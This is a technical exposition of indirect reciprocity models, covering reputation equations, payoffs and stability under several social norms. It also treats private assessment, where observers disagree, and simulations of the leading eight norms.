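The stability conditions so far compare a common rule with rare alternatives. While strategies are still competing, several of them can be common at once, and each has its own share of good players. Let x, y and z be the fractions of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and discriminators, and g_x, g_y and g_z the shares of good players among them. The share in the whole population is then

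g = xg_x + yg_y + zg_z

### An equation for each strategy

Cooperators and discriminators both try to help a good recipient, which earns them a good label with probability ε. Defectors refuse and get one with probability e2. If the recipient is bad, the outcome depends on the norm and on whether the donor tries to help. Let B_C be the chance of a good label after trying to help a bad recipient, and B_D the chance after refusing. With public assessment,

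- dg_x/dt = gε + (1 − g)B_C − g_x
- dg_y/dt = ge2 + (1 − g)B_D − g_y
- dg_z/dt = gε + (1 − g)B_D − g_z

Discriminators share the first term with cooperators and the second with defectors. Weighting the three equations by x, y and z and adding them gives the same linear equation for g as in a population with one strategy, except that P_G and P_B are now averages over the strategies:

- P_G = (1 − y)ε + ye2
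- P_B = xB_C + (1 − x)B_D

The stationary share is again P_B/(1 − P_G + P_B). The table gives a simpler form where possible, using λ = ε − e2. Here λ is the amount by which trying to help a good recipient raises the chance of a good label.

| Norm | B_C | B_D | Stationary share g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | ε | e2 | (e2 + λx)/(1 − λz) |
| Shunning | e2 | e2 | e2/(1 − λ(1 − y)) |
| Simple Standing | 1 − e2 | 1 − e2 | (1 − e2)/(2 − e2 − P_G) |
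| Stern Judging | 1 − ε | 1 − e2 | P_B/(1 − P_G + P_B) |
| Staying | old label | old label | P_G |

Under Staying, labels change only when the recipient is good, so the equation for cooperators is dg_x/dt = g(ε − g_x). The same equation holds for discriminators, and the one for defectors has e2 in place of ε. Averaging the three equations over the population gives dg/dt = g(P_G − g).

The misprint in the Stern Judging equations of Morsky and colleagues gives both defectors and discriminators the line that belongs to cooperators. The paper's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives used to test stability, has a different row for each strategy and agrees with the equations above. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) has general formulas for the chance of a good label after meeting a bad recipient, and for Stern Judging these also yield 1 − ε and 1 − e2.

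### One mixture under five norms

Suppose 20% of players are cooperators, 20% are defectors and 60% are discriminators, and both error rates are 0.05. Then ε = 0.905, λ = 0.855 and P_G = 0.734 under every norm. Under Stern Judging, P_B is 0.2 × 0.095 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.779, so g* = 0.779/1.045 = 0.745. The next table gives the share of good players in each group.

| Norm | Whole population | Cooperators | Defectors | Discriminators |
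|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.454 | 0.905 | 0.050 | 0.438 |
| Shunning | 0.158 | 0.185 | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| Simple Standing | 0.781 | 0.915 | 0.247 | 0.915 |
| Stern Judging | 0.745 | 0.699 | 0.279 | 0.916 |
| Staying | 0.734 | 0.905 | 0.050 | 0.905 |

Discriminators are judged good much less often than cooperators under Scoring but more often under Stern Judging, although discriminators follow the same action rule under both norms. The two groups act differently only when the recipient is bad. Under Scoring, 55% of recipients are bad, and observers judge discriminators bad for refusing to help them and cooperators good for helping. Stern Judging reverses these verdicts, but the gap between the groups is smaller, mainly because only 25% of recipients are bad.

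Observers who excuse a refusal to help someone bad also excuse defectors who happen to meet someone bad, so about a quarter of defectors have a good label under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, compared with 5% under the other norms. Even so, a bad label is a more reliable sign of a defector under Stern Judging than under Scoring. Defectors make up 57% of the players labelled bad under Stern Judging but only 35% under Scoring, where most of the others are discriminators who refused to help someone bad. This share is highest under Staying, at 71%.

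### The proof that reputations converge

Theorists had long used these stationary shares to calculate payoffs, but had proved in only a few cases that reputations converge to them. Morsky and colleagues proved it for the five norms. They held x, y and z fixed, wrote the reputations as a system of differential equations, found the equilibria and calculated the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each one. An equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, because small deviations then die out.

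Under Scoring, the eigenvalues are −1, −1 and λz − 1. The first two describe deviations that leave g unchanged, for example when slightly too many cooperators and slightly too few defectors are labelled good. Donors then meet as many good recipients as before, so each group's deviation fades as its members get new labels, at a rate of one per donation. The third eigenvalue describes deviations in g. Only discriminators respond to the recipient's label, so only they can pass a deviation on, which slows the return. In the example, the third eigenvalue is −0.487, and a deviation in g halves after 1.4 donations per player.

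Shunning, Simple Standing and Stern Judging also have two eigenvalues of −1, and the third is −(1 − P_G + P_B), or −0.316, −1.216 and −1.045 in the example. The equations for these four norms are linear, so negative eigenvalues guarantee convergence from any starting point.

Under Staying, the equilibrium at g = 0 is unstable in mixtures too, because one eigenvalue is P_G, which is positive, and the other two are zero. At the other equilibrium, g = P_G, all three eigenvalues are −P_G. The share of good players again grows logistically from any positive starting value. In the example, it takes 5.8 donations per player to rise from 1% to half of its final value.

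The proof also covers private assessment, where each strategy needs a second equation for how often observers agree. Morsky and colleagues use the Routh–Hurwitz criterion in this case, which determines from a polynomial's coefficients whether all its roots have negative real parts. Because the private equations are nonlinear, the test shows only that reputations return to equilibrium after small disturbances, and does not by itself rule out lasting cycles further from equilibrium.

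Morsky and colleagues leave open what happens under third-order norms, in small populations, on networks, and when observers watch a donor several times before judging. They mention unpublished work in which repeated observation prevents convergence, and a model where observers infer a donor's intentions and reputations converge only for some parameter values. Games with more players may cause similar problems. For three-player games, *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* selects the stable equilibrium with the highest reputation, which suggests that there can be more than one.

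### From reputations to payoffs

A recipient gets help from every cooperator, and from discriminators if the recipient's label is good. Counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, the payoffs are

- cooperators: (1 − e1)[b(x + zg_x) − c]
- defectors: (1 − e1)b(x + zg_y)
- discriminators: (1 − e1)[b(x + zg_z) − cg]

These are the payoffs in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, except that the paper omits the common factor 1 − e1, which affects only the speed of change. With b = 3 and c = 1, the example gives:

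| Norm | Cooperators | Defectors | Discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 1.17 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Shunning | −0.06 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Simple Standing | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| Stern Judging | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| Staying | 1.17 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

In the replicator equation, the standard model of strategy change, a strategy grows in proportion to how much more it earns than the population average:

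dx/dt = x(π_x − π̄)

where π_x is the cooperators' payoff and π̄ the average. The equations for y and z have the same form. Scoring is the only norm in the table under which cooperators currently grow faster than discriminators.

Two comparisons explain the table. Discriminators and defectors treat only good recipients differently. Under every norm except Staying, the discriminators' payoff exceeds the defectors' by

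(1 − e1)g(bλz − c)

so discriminators do better than defectors exactly when z > c/(bλ), however many cooperators there are. In the example this threshold is 0.39.

Discriminators and cooperators treat only bad recipients differently. A discriminator who refuses one saves c. Refusing also changes the chance of a good label, which matters only to the fraction z of donors who use labels. The discriminators' advantage over cooperators is

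- (1 − e1)(1 − g)(c − bλz) under Scoring
- (1 − e1)(1 − g)c under Shunning, Simple Standing and Staying
- (1 − e1)(1 − g)(c + bλz) under Stern Judging

Cooperators therefore always earn less than discriminators under the last four norms and eventually disappear. Discriminators then win if their initial share was above the threshold, and defectors win if it was below.

Staying has a different threshold, which Sasaki and colleagues derive as

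z = ce2 / [λ(b − c)]

Under Staying, the threshold in the example is only 0.029. Discriminators in a population of defectors almost always meet bad recipients, and observers do not judge those meetings, so discriminators who have gained a good label can keep it and help each other. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and errors of 0.01, Sasaki and colleagues find a threshold of about 0.02 under Staying. For the other four norms they report 0.66, although the formula gives 0.69.

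### Why defectors eventually win under Scoring

If the share of discriminators, z, equals c/(bλ), the reputation that a donor gains by helping under Scoring is worth what the help costs, whoever receives it. Cooperators, who help everyone, then earn the same as discriminators, who help some people, and defectors, who help nobody. If z is higher, the players who help more earn more, and if z is lower, they earn less.

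The mixtures with z = c/(bλ) form a line of equilibria. From the starting point in the example, the share of cooperators grows and defectors nearly die out. The population settles at about 61% cooperators, 39% discriminators and 0.1% defectors. Donors then help 90% of the time, more often than in a population of discriminators under Stern Judging, and each player earns 1.79.

Nothing keeps the population there, because extra defectors also earn 1.79. The line attracts nearby populations as long as cooperators make up more than e2/(1 − λ), here 34.5%, of the players who are not discriminators. Random changes can move the population along the line until cooperators fall below this share. A small loss of discriminators is then enough to start a decline that ends with everyone defecting. Sasaki and colleagues describe this drift and find that it occurs only under Scoring.

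### The debate over mixtures

Researchers in the early 2000s disagreed about whether such a mixture could sustain cooperation. Without errors, cooperators and discriminators who all start with good labels behave identically, so any mixture in which discriminators exceed a fraction c/b can keep defectors out. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* that this protection fails once errors occur. In the equations above, cooperators earn more than discriminators when discriminators are common, so selection reduces z until defectors do equally well.

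Michael Fishman replied that a mixture can repel defectors if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds, whereas Panchanathan and Boyd had assumed a constant chance of another round. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, considered both assumptions unrealistic. In their model, players enter the population one at a time and interact at different ages, and discriminators treat recipients they know nothing about as good. The discriminators' advantage over defectors then equals the cooperators' advantage over defectors multiplied by the fraction of recipients whom discriminators try to help. Therefore, when cooperators and discriminators earn the same, defectors also earn that amount. This result supported Panchanathan and Boyd. It held for any distribution of lifetimes, and even if the strategies had different error rates.

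Brandt and Sigmund then considered what happens if people get to know more of the population as they grow older. Discriminators would recognize more bad recipients and refuse more often late in life, so people should become "more tightfisted with age". They conclude that a mixture of cooperators and discriminators can then resist defectors, provided that players are likely enough to have more than one round.

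Their formulas give the more exact condition that players must know more recipients in their last round than on average in earlier rounds. Refusing to help in the last round saves the cost of helping without any later loss from a bad reputation. If discriminators refuse more often in that round, they can therefore match the cooperators' payoff in a population with more discriminators, where defectors do worse.

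For example, suppose everyone plays seven rounds, and the chance of knowing a recipient's label rises from 30% in the first round to 90% in the last. With b = 3, c = 1, help that fails 5% of the time and no assessment errors, the stable mixture contains 74% discriminators and 26% cooperators. A defector would earn 0.09 less per round than the others.

But if every round is equally likely to be a player's last, as Panchanathan and Boyd assumed, last rounds are on average no different from other rounds. Defectors then earn the same as everyone else again, however quickly people's knowledge grows. The reply depends on lifetimes being at least somewhat predictable. That seems reasonable for humans, but perhaps less so for traders on an anonymous online market.

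Other models produce stable mixtures through different limits on information. According to IIASA's *Joint evolution of cooperation and information gathering*, defectors cannot invade a mixture of cooperators and discriminators if discriminators are common enough and observe each other more often than they observe other types. In *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, observers allow for possible errors when they judge. Under Scoring, this creates a curve of equilibria where all three strategies coexist. Most nearby populations move toward the curve, but cooperation still becomes unstable if discriminators are lost at its lower end. The curve disappears if errors are too frequent.

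### When strategies change as fast as reputations

All these payoff calculations assume that reputations have settled before strategies change. If both change at similar speeds, current payoffs depend partly on past behavior, and players may draw the wrong conclusions from them.

A discriminator in the example who switches to defection under Stern Judging starts with the discriminators' 92% chance of a good label. This chance falls towards the defectors' 28% only as she takes new turns as donor. The extra help she receives during the decline is worth 1.09 in total, but a defector whose chance has already settled at 28% earns 0.38 less per pair of turns than a discriminator. For about her first 2.7 turns as donor, her total payoff is therefore higher than if she had not switched. If others compare payoffs during that time, they will copy a strategy that loses in the long run.

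Such switches also affect the reputation equations. When x, y and z are fixed, the share of good defectors changes only through new assessments, but a player who switches to defection brings their old reputation into the group. If many discriminators become defectors at once, the share of good defectors will temporarily be higher than the equations predict.

Short lives have a similar effect. Suppose everyone in each generation starts with a good label. Under Scoring, the difference between the cooperators' and defectors' shares of good players grows from zero as λ(1 − e^(−t)). Over a life of 1.25 donations, the average in Nowak and Sigmund's first simulations, this difference averages 0.37, compared with 0.855 once reputations have settled. Cooperators then earn more than defectors only if at least 91% of the population are discriminators, compared with 39% with settled reputations. With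 20 donations per life, this threshold is 41%.

How slowly strategies must change depends on the norm and on the current mixture. Staying's low threshold is especially sensitive to how fast strategies change. Near this threshold, only 7.5% of players are good. Labels change only in meetings with good recipients, so deviations take about nine donations per player to halve. If strategies change faster than that, the few discriminators may disappear before their better reputations can help them.

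### Judging people by the standing of their strategy

In all these models, discriminators look up each recipient's own label. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (June 2026) examines donors who sometimes use the reputation of a whole group instead. A group is everyone who follows the same strategy, and its reputation is its stationary share of good players.

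In the model, nearly everyone follows a resident strategy, and a rare few follow a mutant strategy. Residents always use the recipient's individual label. With probability ν, a mutant donor ignores that label and treats the recipient as good with a probability equal to the share of residents judged good. If that share is 90%, the mutant treats a random 90% of recipients as good in these cases, including some labelled bad. Because mutants are too rare to affect the residents' share, the equation for the share of mutants judged good is linear even under third-order norms, and so has a single solution.

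The paper searches the same 4,096 combinations as Ohtsuki and Iwasa, with b = 1.5, c = 1 and both error rates at 0.02. It excludes general defection and counts each pair of mirror images, in which the two labels are swapped, as one combination. The number of stable combinations rises from 25 at ν = 0 to 44 at ν = 0.2, 57 at ν = 0.6 and 60 at ν = 1. Every combination that is stable without stereotyping remains stable with it.

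Eight of the new combinations achieve nearly the same payoffs as the leading eight. They use the same eight assessment rules but prescribe the opposite action when a bad donor meets a bad recipient. Under Stern Judging, for example, a bad donor following the new action rule helps a bad recipient, which lowers the donor's payoff by c and makes the donor more likely to be labelled bad. Without stereotyping, mutants who refuse to help in this situation can therefore invade.

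Since two bad players rarely meet, their advantage is small, and occasional mistakes from stereotyping are enough to cancel it. For small error rates, the value of ν needed under Stern Judging is roughly

(e1 + e2)(b + c)/(2b)

At the paper's baseline this is 0.033, or 0.039 when the approximation includes its next term. Across the eight norms, the required values range from about 0.007 to 0.07.

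The paper concludes that group impressions can support cooperation if they reflect how the group behaves. However, only the mutants stereotype in this model, which makes them less accurate, so more resident strategies can resist them, as expected. A mutant who followed the usual Stern Judging action rule and looked at individual labels could still invade. Stereotyping also gives no extra protection against unconditional defectors, because they ignore reputations. Testing whether judging people by their strategy helps a community would require letting residents stereotype too, and the group's standing would then affect the behaviour that produces it.

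## The stationary share when observers disagree

With public assessment, a list of N labels describes the reputations of N players. When observers form opinions privately, describing reputations takes an image matrix, a table with a row for each observer and a column for each player. The entry in row k and column i is 1 if k regards i as good, and 0 otherwise. The share of good players, g, is then the fraction of ones in the table, which is also the probability that a random observer regards a random player as good.

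When observers disagree, the share g of players judged good no longer determines by itself how g will change, because discriminators act on their own opinion of the recipient, while observers judge them using a possibly different opinion. If g is one half, donor and observer may agree about every recipient, or about only half of them if good opinions are scattered at random. The equation for g must therefore also contain the agreement g2, the probability that two random observers both regard a random player as good.

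### Adding agreement to the rate equation

A donor and an observer can each regard a recipient as good or bad, which gives four combinations of opinions. B_C is again the chance that the observer labels the donor good after the donor tries to help someone the observer regards as bad, and B_D is the chance of a good label if the donor refuses.

| Donor's opinion of the recipient | Observer's opinion of the recipient | Probability | Donor's chance of a good label |
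|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | g2 | ε |
| bad | good | g − g2 | e2 |
| good | bad | g − g2 | B_C |
| bad | bad | 1 − 2g + g2 | B_D |

In a population of discriminators, this gives

dg/dt = εg2 + (e2 + B_C)(g − g2) + B_D(1 − 2g + g2) − g

If everyone agrees, the two middle cases disappear and the public equation returns. Morsky and colleagues derive the private equation separately for each norm. Without execution errors, and with q = 1 − 2e2 as before, the stationary shares satisfy

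- Stern Judging: 1 − g = e2 + 2q(g − g2)
- Simple Standing: 1 − g = e2 + q(g − g2)
- Shunning: g = e2 + qg2
- Scoring: g = 1/2

In the first two lines, 1 − g is the share of bad opinions. Assessment errors contribute e2, as they do under public assessment, and disagreement contributes the rest. Under Stern Judging, either kind of disagreement harms the donor, because observers condemn both refusing to help someone they like and helping someone they dislike. Under Simple Standing, they condemn only the refusal, so disagreement harms the donor half as much. Observers who use Scoring ignore the recipient, so disagreement about recipients cannot change g.

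Murase and Hilbe write the equation in terms of g2/g, the conditional probability that a second observer regards a player as good if the first one does. For a given norm, this probability determines g, whether people agree because they saw the same act or because they gossiped.

### One observer for each act

In the simplest private model, exactly one random person sees each act, so no two people base their opinion of a donor on the same event, and their opinions are independent. In the equations of Morsky and colleagues, g2 equals g² at equilibrium if everyone is a discriminator.

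For Stern Judging, substituting g² for g2 gives

2qg² − (1 + 2q)g + 1 − e2 = 0

The roots are 1/2 and (1 − e2)/(1 − 2e2). The second is greater than one, so the stationary share must be 1/2. This is true for any error rate below 1/2, so even observers who almost never make mistakes end up with opinions no better than coin tosses. One-sided execution errors do not change the result.

For Shunning the equation is qg² − g + e2 = 0, and its smaller root is 0.052 at e2 = 0.05. For Simple Standing it is

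qg² − 2(1 − e2)g + 1 − e2 = 0

and the root below one simplifies to

g* = 1 / (1 + √(e2/(1 − e2)))

which is 0.813 at e2 = 0.05. Le and Baek (2025), in *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness*, obtain equivalent formulas from a model in which opinions can take any value between 0 and 1.

| Norm | Public g*, e1 = 0, e2 = 0.05 | Private g*, e1 = 0, e2 = 0.05 | Public cooperation rate, e1 = e2 = 0.05 | Private cooperation rate, e1 = e2 = 0.05 |
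|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 0.95 | 0.813 | 0.864 | 0.722 |
| Stern Judging | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.864 | 0.475 |
| Scoring | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| Shunning | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.328 | 0.050 |

The cooperation rate is still (1 − e1)g*, because a discriminator tries to help exactly when her own opinion of the recipient is good.

Simple Standing does best, but its share of good players falls much more than the table first suggests. The share of bad opinions is e2 under public assessment and roughly √e2 with independent opinions, which is far larger when e2 is small. With independent opinions, the share of good players is 0.909 instead of 0.99 at e2 = 0.01, and 0.969 instead of 0.999 at e2 = 0.001. Reducing e2 a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, makes bad opinions only about eight times rarer.

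The share of good players falls even more under the Staying norm, from 0.95 to 0.5, the same value as under Scoring. Under Staying, observers do not judge donors who meet a bad recipient. The observers who do judge all regard the recipient as good, but opinions are independent, so they cannot infer the donor's opinion from their own. They see the donor help with probability g and refuse otherwise, and they approve of help and condemn refusal, as they would under Scoring.

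Opinions are less independent if the population contains several strategies, because people can then agree about the defectors and unconditional cooperators. An example is the earlier mixture of 20% cooperators, 20% defectors and 60% discriminators, with both error rates at 0.05. Under Simple Standing, the equations of Morsky and colleagues give g = 0.714 and g2 = 0.553, whereas g2 would equal g², or 0.509, if opinions were independent. Observers regard discriminators as good 78% of the time, compared with 76% in a population of only discriminators.

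### How one mistaken opinion spreads

The norms differ so much because a mistaken opinion can create others. Suppose that everyone judges by Stern Judging and thinks well of everyone else, except that Ann has come to regard Bob as bad by mistake. There are no further errors, and each act still has one observer. Ann's opinion can spread in two ways:

- Ann meets Bob and refuses to help him. Carol sees this and, since she regards Bob as good, concludes that Ann is bad.
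- Dave meets Bob and helps him. Ann sees this and, since she regards Bob as bad, concludes that Dave is bad.

Everyone in this story has followed the norm correctly. Each of the two events happens once on average before Ann revises her opinion of Bob, so one bad opinion leads to two new ones before it disappears. If x is the share of bad opinions, then

dx/dt = x(1 − 2x)

where one unit of time is long enough for each opinion to be revised once on average. The number of bad opinions at first grows exponentially, and growth stops only at one half, where a donor is as likely to gain from a disagreement as to lose. Starting from 1% bad opinions, the share reaches 25% after each opinion has been revised about four times. This takes a long time if each act has only one observer. In a village of 100 people, each donation changes at most one of the 99 opinions that others hold of the donor, so four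 revisions require nearly 400 donations per player.

Under Simple Standing, Ann would approve of Dave, because observers accept any action towards a bad recipient. Only Carol's judgment of Ann remains, so a mistaken opinion produces about one more before it disappears. The number of mistaken opinions would stay constant if donor and observer never both regarded the recipient as bad. When they do, with probability x², the observer excuses the refusal, which gives dx/dt = −x². Assessment errors add new bad opinions at a rate of about e2, so the two effects balance when x is about √e2.

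Shunning has both of Stern Judging's routes for spreading a bad opinion and never excuses a refusal, so bad opinions take over almost completely.

### When everyone sees the same act

In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) study a model in which everyone sees every act and judges it independently, with an error probability of e2 for each observer. This is the opposite extreme to a single observer. Donors can make execution errors in both directions, so a donor who means to refuse helps with probability e1.

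They describe each player by a goodness p, the fraction of the population that regards the player as good. In the image matrix, p is the average of the player's column. Suppose a donor meets a recipient with goodness p. The donor regards the recipient as good with probability p, and therefore helps with probability

h(p) = (1 − e1)p + e1(1 − p)

All observers now revise their opinion of the donor. A fraction p of them regard the recipient as good and the rest as bad, so the norm determines what fraction will approve of the donor. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call the donor's new goodness the C-map if the donor helped and the D-map if the donor refused. Neither map depends on the donor's previous goodness.

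| Norm | C-map: donor's goodness after helping | D-map: donor's goodness after refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | e2 + qp | 1 − e2 − qp |
| Simple Standing | 1 − e2 | 1 − e2 − qp |
| Shunning | e2 + qp | e2 |
| Scoring | 1 − e2 | e2 |

Let φ(p) be the distribution of goodness among players. In an infinite population it changes according to

∂φ(p)/∂t = −φ(p) + ∫ [h(p′)δ(p − C(p′)) + (1 − h(p′))δ(p − D(p′))] φ(p′) dp′

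The first term removes players with goodness p when they act as donors and receive new opinions. The integral runs over recipients of every goodness p′ and adds donors whose new goodness is p. The function δ is an infinitely narrow spike, because without sampling noise each map gives one exact value.

Under Scoring, both maps are constant, so players fall into two groups. The half who have just helped have a goodness of 1 − e2, and the half who have just refused have a goodness of e2. As under public assessment, symmetric execution errors do not change this result.

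Under Stern Judging, both maps bring the donor's goodness closer to one half than the recipient's was, shrinking the distance by the factor q whether the donor helps or refuses. After many donations, every player's goodness is one half. Uchida and Sasaki had already derived this value for the average player in 2013.

The decline can be slow, however. The average squared distance from one half shrinks at the rate 1 − q², which equals 4e2(1 − e2). With e1 = 0, e2 = 0.05 and all opinions good at the start, 71% are still good after five donations per player, and 51% after 20. With e2 = 0.001, the share takes about 170 donations per player to fall from 100% to 75%. A short-lived community with very accurate observers could therefore use Stern Judging for some time before its opinions lost their meaning.

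Simple Standing leads to infinitely many groups. Anyone who helps moves to the first group, with a goodness of 1 − e2, whatever the recipient's reputation. Anyone who refuses a recipient from the first group moves to the second, where goodness is much lower. Anyone who refuses a recipient from the second group moves to the third, and so on. When both error rates are 0.1, the first six goodness values are as follows.

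| The donor's last action | Goodness | Share of players |
|---|---|---|
| helped anyone | 0.90 | 71% |
| refused a recipient with goodness 0.90 | 0.18 | 13% |
| refused a recipient with goodness 0.18 | 0.76 | 10% |
| refused a recipient with goodness 0.76 | 0.30 | 3% |
| refused a recipient with goodness 0.30 | 0.66 | 2% |
| refused a recipient with goodness 0.66 | 0.37 | 1% |

Under Simple Standing, about 17% of players have a goodness below one half, and most of them refused someone whom nearly everyone else regards as good. Some players have worse reputations than anyone would under Stern Judging, which Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find surprising because observers approve of more actions under Simple Standing. This happens because most people have excellent reputations, so nearly all observers condemn a donor who refuses one of them. The average goodness is 0.765, compared with 0.833 if assessment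 were public.

In a finite population, the number of observers who make a mistake varies by chance, which widens each spike into a narrow peak. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki approximate the distribution as a sum of Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves. Each new judgment adds a variance of e2(1 − e2)/N, while the map multiplies the existing variance among recipients by the square of its slope. They treat the probability of help as constant within each peak, which is accurate if N is large and the peaks are narrow.

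The curves calculated from this approximation closely fit the simulated distributions under all four norms. The simulations used 500 players with e1 = e2 = 0.1, and the results were averaged over 1,000 snapshots. Under Stern Judging, the distribution had a single peak at one half, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.022.

### Why shared observation helps Simple Standing

With e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.05, the formulas of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki give a share of good players of 0.902 under Simple Standing when everyone sees each act. This is closer to the public value of 0.95 than to the 0.813 for independent opinions. The share barely rises under the other three norms, staying at one half for Stern Judging and Scoring and at about 0.05 for Shunning.

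Suppose again that only Ann regards Bob as bad, but that everyone sees her refuse to help him. Nearly everyone now condemns Ann. Because they agree about her, those who later refuse to help her keep their good reputations. Once Ann helps somebody, nearly everyone approves of her again. Disagreement comes mainly from recent assessment errors and has a probability of about e2. The share of bad opinions is therefore about 2e2, as Murase and Hilbe also calculate. Half of these bad opinions come directly from errors and half from refusals that observers consider unjustified.

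Under Stern Judging, shared observation cannot restore agreement in this way. If only Ann considers Bob bad, then only Ann condemns Dave for helping him. The disagreement about Bob thus leads to a disagreement about Dave, whereas under Simple Standing help removes old disagreements.

The agreement g2 is the average of p² over all players, so g2 − g² is the variance of p across players. Observers therefore agree more often than chance would predict only if some players have better reputations than others. Average goodness is one half under both Stern Judging and Scoring, but with e2 = 0.05 the agreement is 0.25 under Stern Judging and 0.45 under Scoring. Observers who use Stern Judging agree no more often than if each had tossed a coin, while those who use Scoring largely agree about who is good.

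### Why an equation for agreement is not enough

It might seem possible to add one equation for g2 and solve the two together. For Simple Standing with e1 = 0, averaging the square of the donor's new goodness gives

dg2/dt = average of [p(1 − e2)² + (1 − p)(1 − e2 − qp)²] − g2

Multiplying out the second product gives a term in p³, so the equation for g2 contains g3, the probability that three random observers all regard a player as good. The equation for g3 in turn contains g4, and so on. According to Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, Okada and colleagues assumed a single observer for each act to avoid these infinitely many equations. Solving for the whole distribution also avoids them, and it allows people to share observations.

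Stern Judging is an exception, because the terms in p³ from helping and refusing cancel. Two linear equations then give the unique solution g = 1/2 and g2 = 1/4. For Scoring, both maps are constant and the equation for g is enough.

Third-order norms are even harder to analyze, because an observer's new opinion of a donor also depends on the old one. Column averages are no longer enough to predict the next judgment, since it also matters whether the observers who consider the donor good are the same ones who consider the recipient good. Researchers have therefore relied on simulations for most of the leading eight.

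### Simulations of the leading eight

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated all eight norms in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Schmid (2021) reprints the study with its full results in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*. In each simulation, 30 players followed one of the norms, 30 always helped and 30 never did. Players not involved in an interaction saw it with probability 0.9, and everyone who learned of an action misperceived it with probability 0.05. After two million interactions, or about 22,000 donations per player, the effect of the initial opinions had disappeared in nearly every case.

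The table shows how often players who followed the norm regarded each group as good. The last column gives the average share of players who followed the norm in separate simulations, where 50 players imitated more successful strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1. The only alternatives to the norm were unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

| Norm | Verdict on a good donor who helps a bad recipient | Own group regarded as good | Cooperators regarded as good | Defectors regarded as good | Share following the norm under evolution |
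|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| L7 (Staying) | good | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

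Followers of the four norms that condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient think worst of each other. This verdict has no effect on g* under public assessment. Under private assessment, however, good discriminators often help people whom some observers regard as bad, so the verdict lowers the share of players judged good from about 88% to at most 65%.

Under L8, the share of players judged good falls to zero in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues because the errors they simulated were errors in perceiving the donor's action. L8 observers judge a bad donor who meets a bad recipient to be bad whatever the donor does, so misreading the action cannot create a good opinion once all opinions are bad. If observers sometimes assigned the wrong label instead, a few good opinions would always remain.

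Cooperation rates followed the same pattern in populations where everyone used the same norm and saw every act. Under L6 and L8, even very rare errors prevented high cooperation. L2 and L5 were more sensitive to errors than the remaining four, and under L2 the cooperation rate fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%.

When strategies could evolve, cooperation survived only with L1, L2 or L7, and its average rate usually remained below 70%. L2 was by far the most common of these, but its followers often refused to help each other, so its success did not increase cooperation much. L8's followers made up half of the population on average but produced no cooperation, because they regarded everyone as bad and behaved exactly like defectors. With L3 to L6, defectors took over almost completely, and so many of them had good labels that the norm could hardly return.

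To test the effect of a single disagreement, Hilbe and colleagues also started with a population in which everyone considered everyone else good, except for one player who considered one other player bad. There were no further errors, and everyone saw every act. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, the population always returned to unanimous good opinions. Under L4, L6, L7 and L8, it could split into two camps whose members considered everyone in their own camp good and everyone in the other bad.

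These four norms condemn a bad donor for helping a bad recipient. When two members of one camp help each other, the other camp sees a bad donor helping a bad recipient and still judges the donor bad. Under the other four norms, observers approve of such help, so the camps cannot last.

A split is possible but far from certain under L4 and L7, and their followers still regarded each other as good more than 85% of the time in the main simulations. Recovery speed also matters, because new errors may occur before recovery is complete. The average recovery time grows roughly in proportion to the population size N for four of the eight norms, and as N log N for the others, including L2. Under L6 and L8, the initial disagreement leads to one further defection on average, even though everyone observes everything and nobody makes another mistake.

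### Observers with unequal error rates

All these models give every observer the same error rate, but some people are more careful than others. In *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, Le and Baek gave each of 100 players a fixed assessment error rate between 0 and 1/2. Everyone used the same norm and saw every act.

Under Simple Standing, an observer with error rate σ regards a fraction of about

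(3 − 2σ)/4

of the others as good. The most careful observers thus think well of 75% of people and the most careless of 50%. To see which way carelessness changes opinions under a given norm, Le and Baek consider a population where every opinion is half good. Under Simple Standing, the norm then approves of a donor with probability 3/4, because observers excuse everyone who meets a bad recipient and half of those who meet a good one. Errors pull this figure down towards one half. L1, L2, L4 and L5 also have values above one half, so careless observers think worse of others under these norms too. Under L8 the value is only 3/8, and careless observers think better of others than careful ones do.

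This affects payoffs because people help those they regard as good. Under L8, careless observers help more often than careful ones but receive hardly any more help, so they earn less. Of the eight norms, L8 had the clearest negative correlation between error rate and payoff. Under Simple Standing, careless observers help less often and so save the cost of helping, and Le and Baek found no heavy penalty for being careless. L8 therefore protects accurate judgment best, but careful people under L8 help almost nobody.

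*Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* explains the result for Simple Standing. Le and Baek assume that all residents have the same error rate and add one player with a higher rate. Let r = c/b. The careless player earns less than the residents if the residents' error rate is below

(3 − 2r − √(1 + 4r − 4r²)) / 4

and more if it is above. The threshold is 0.146 for b/c = 2 and 0.24 for b/c = 3.

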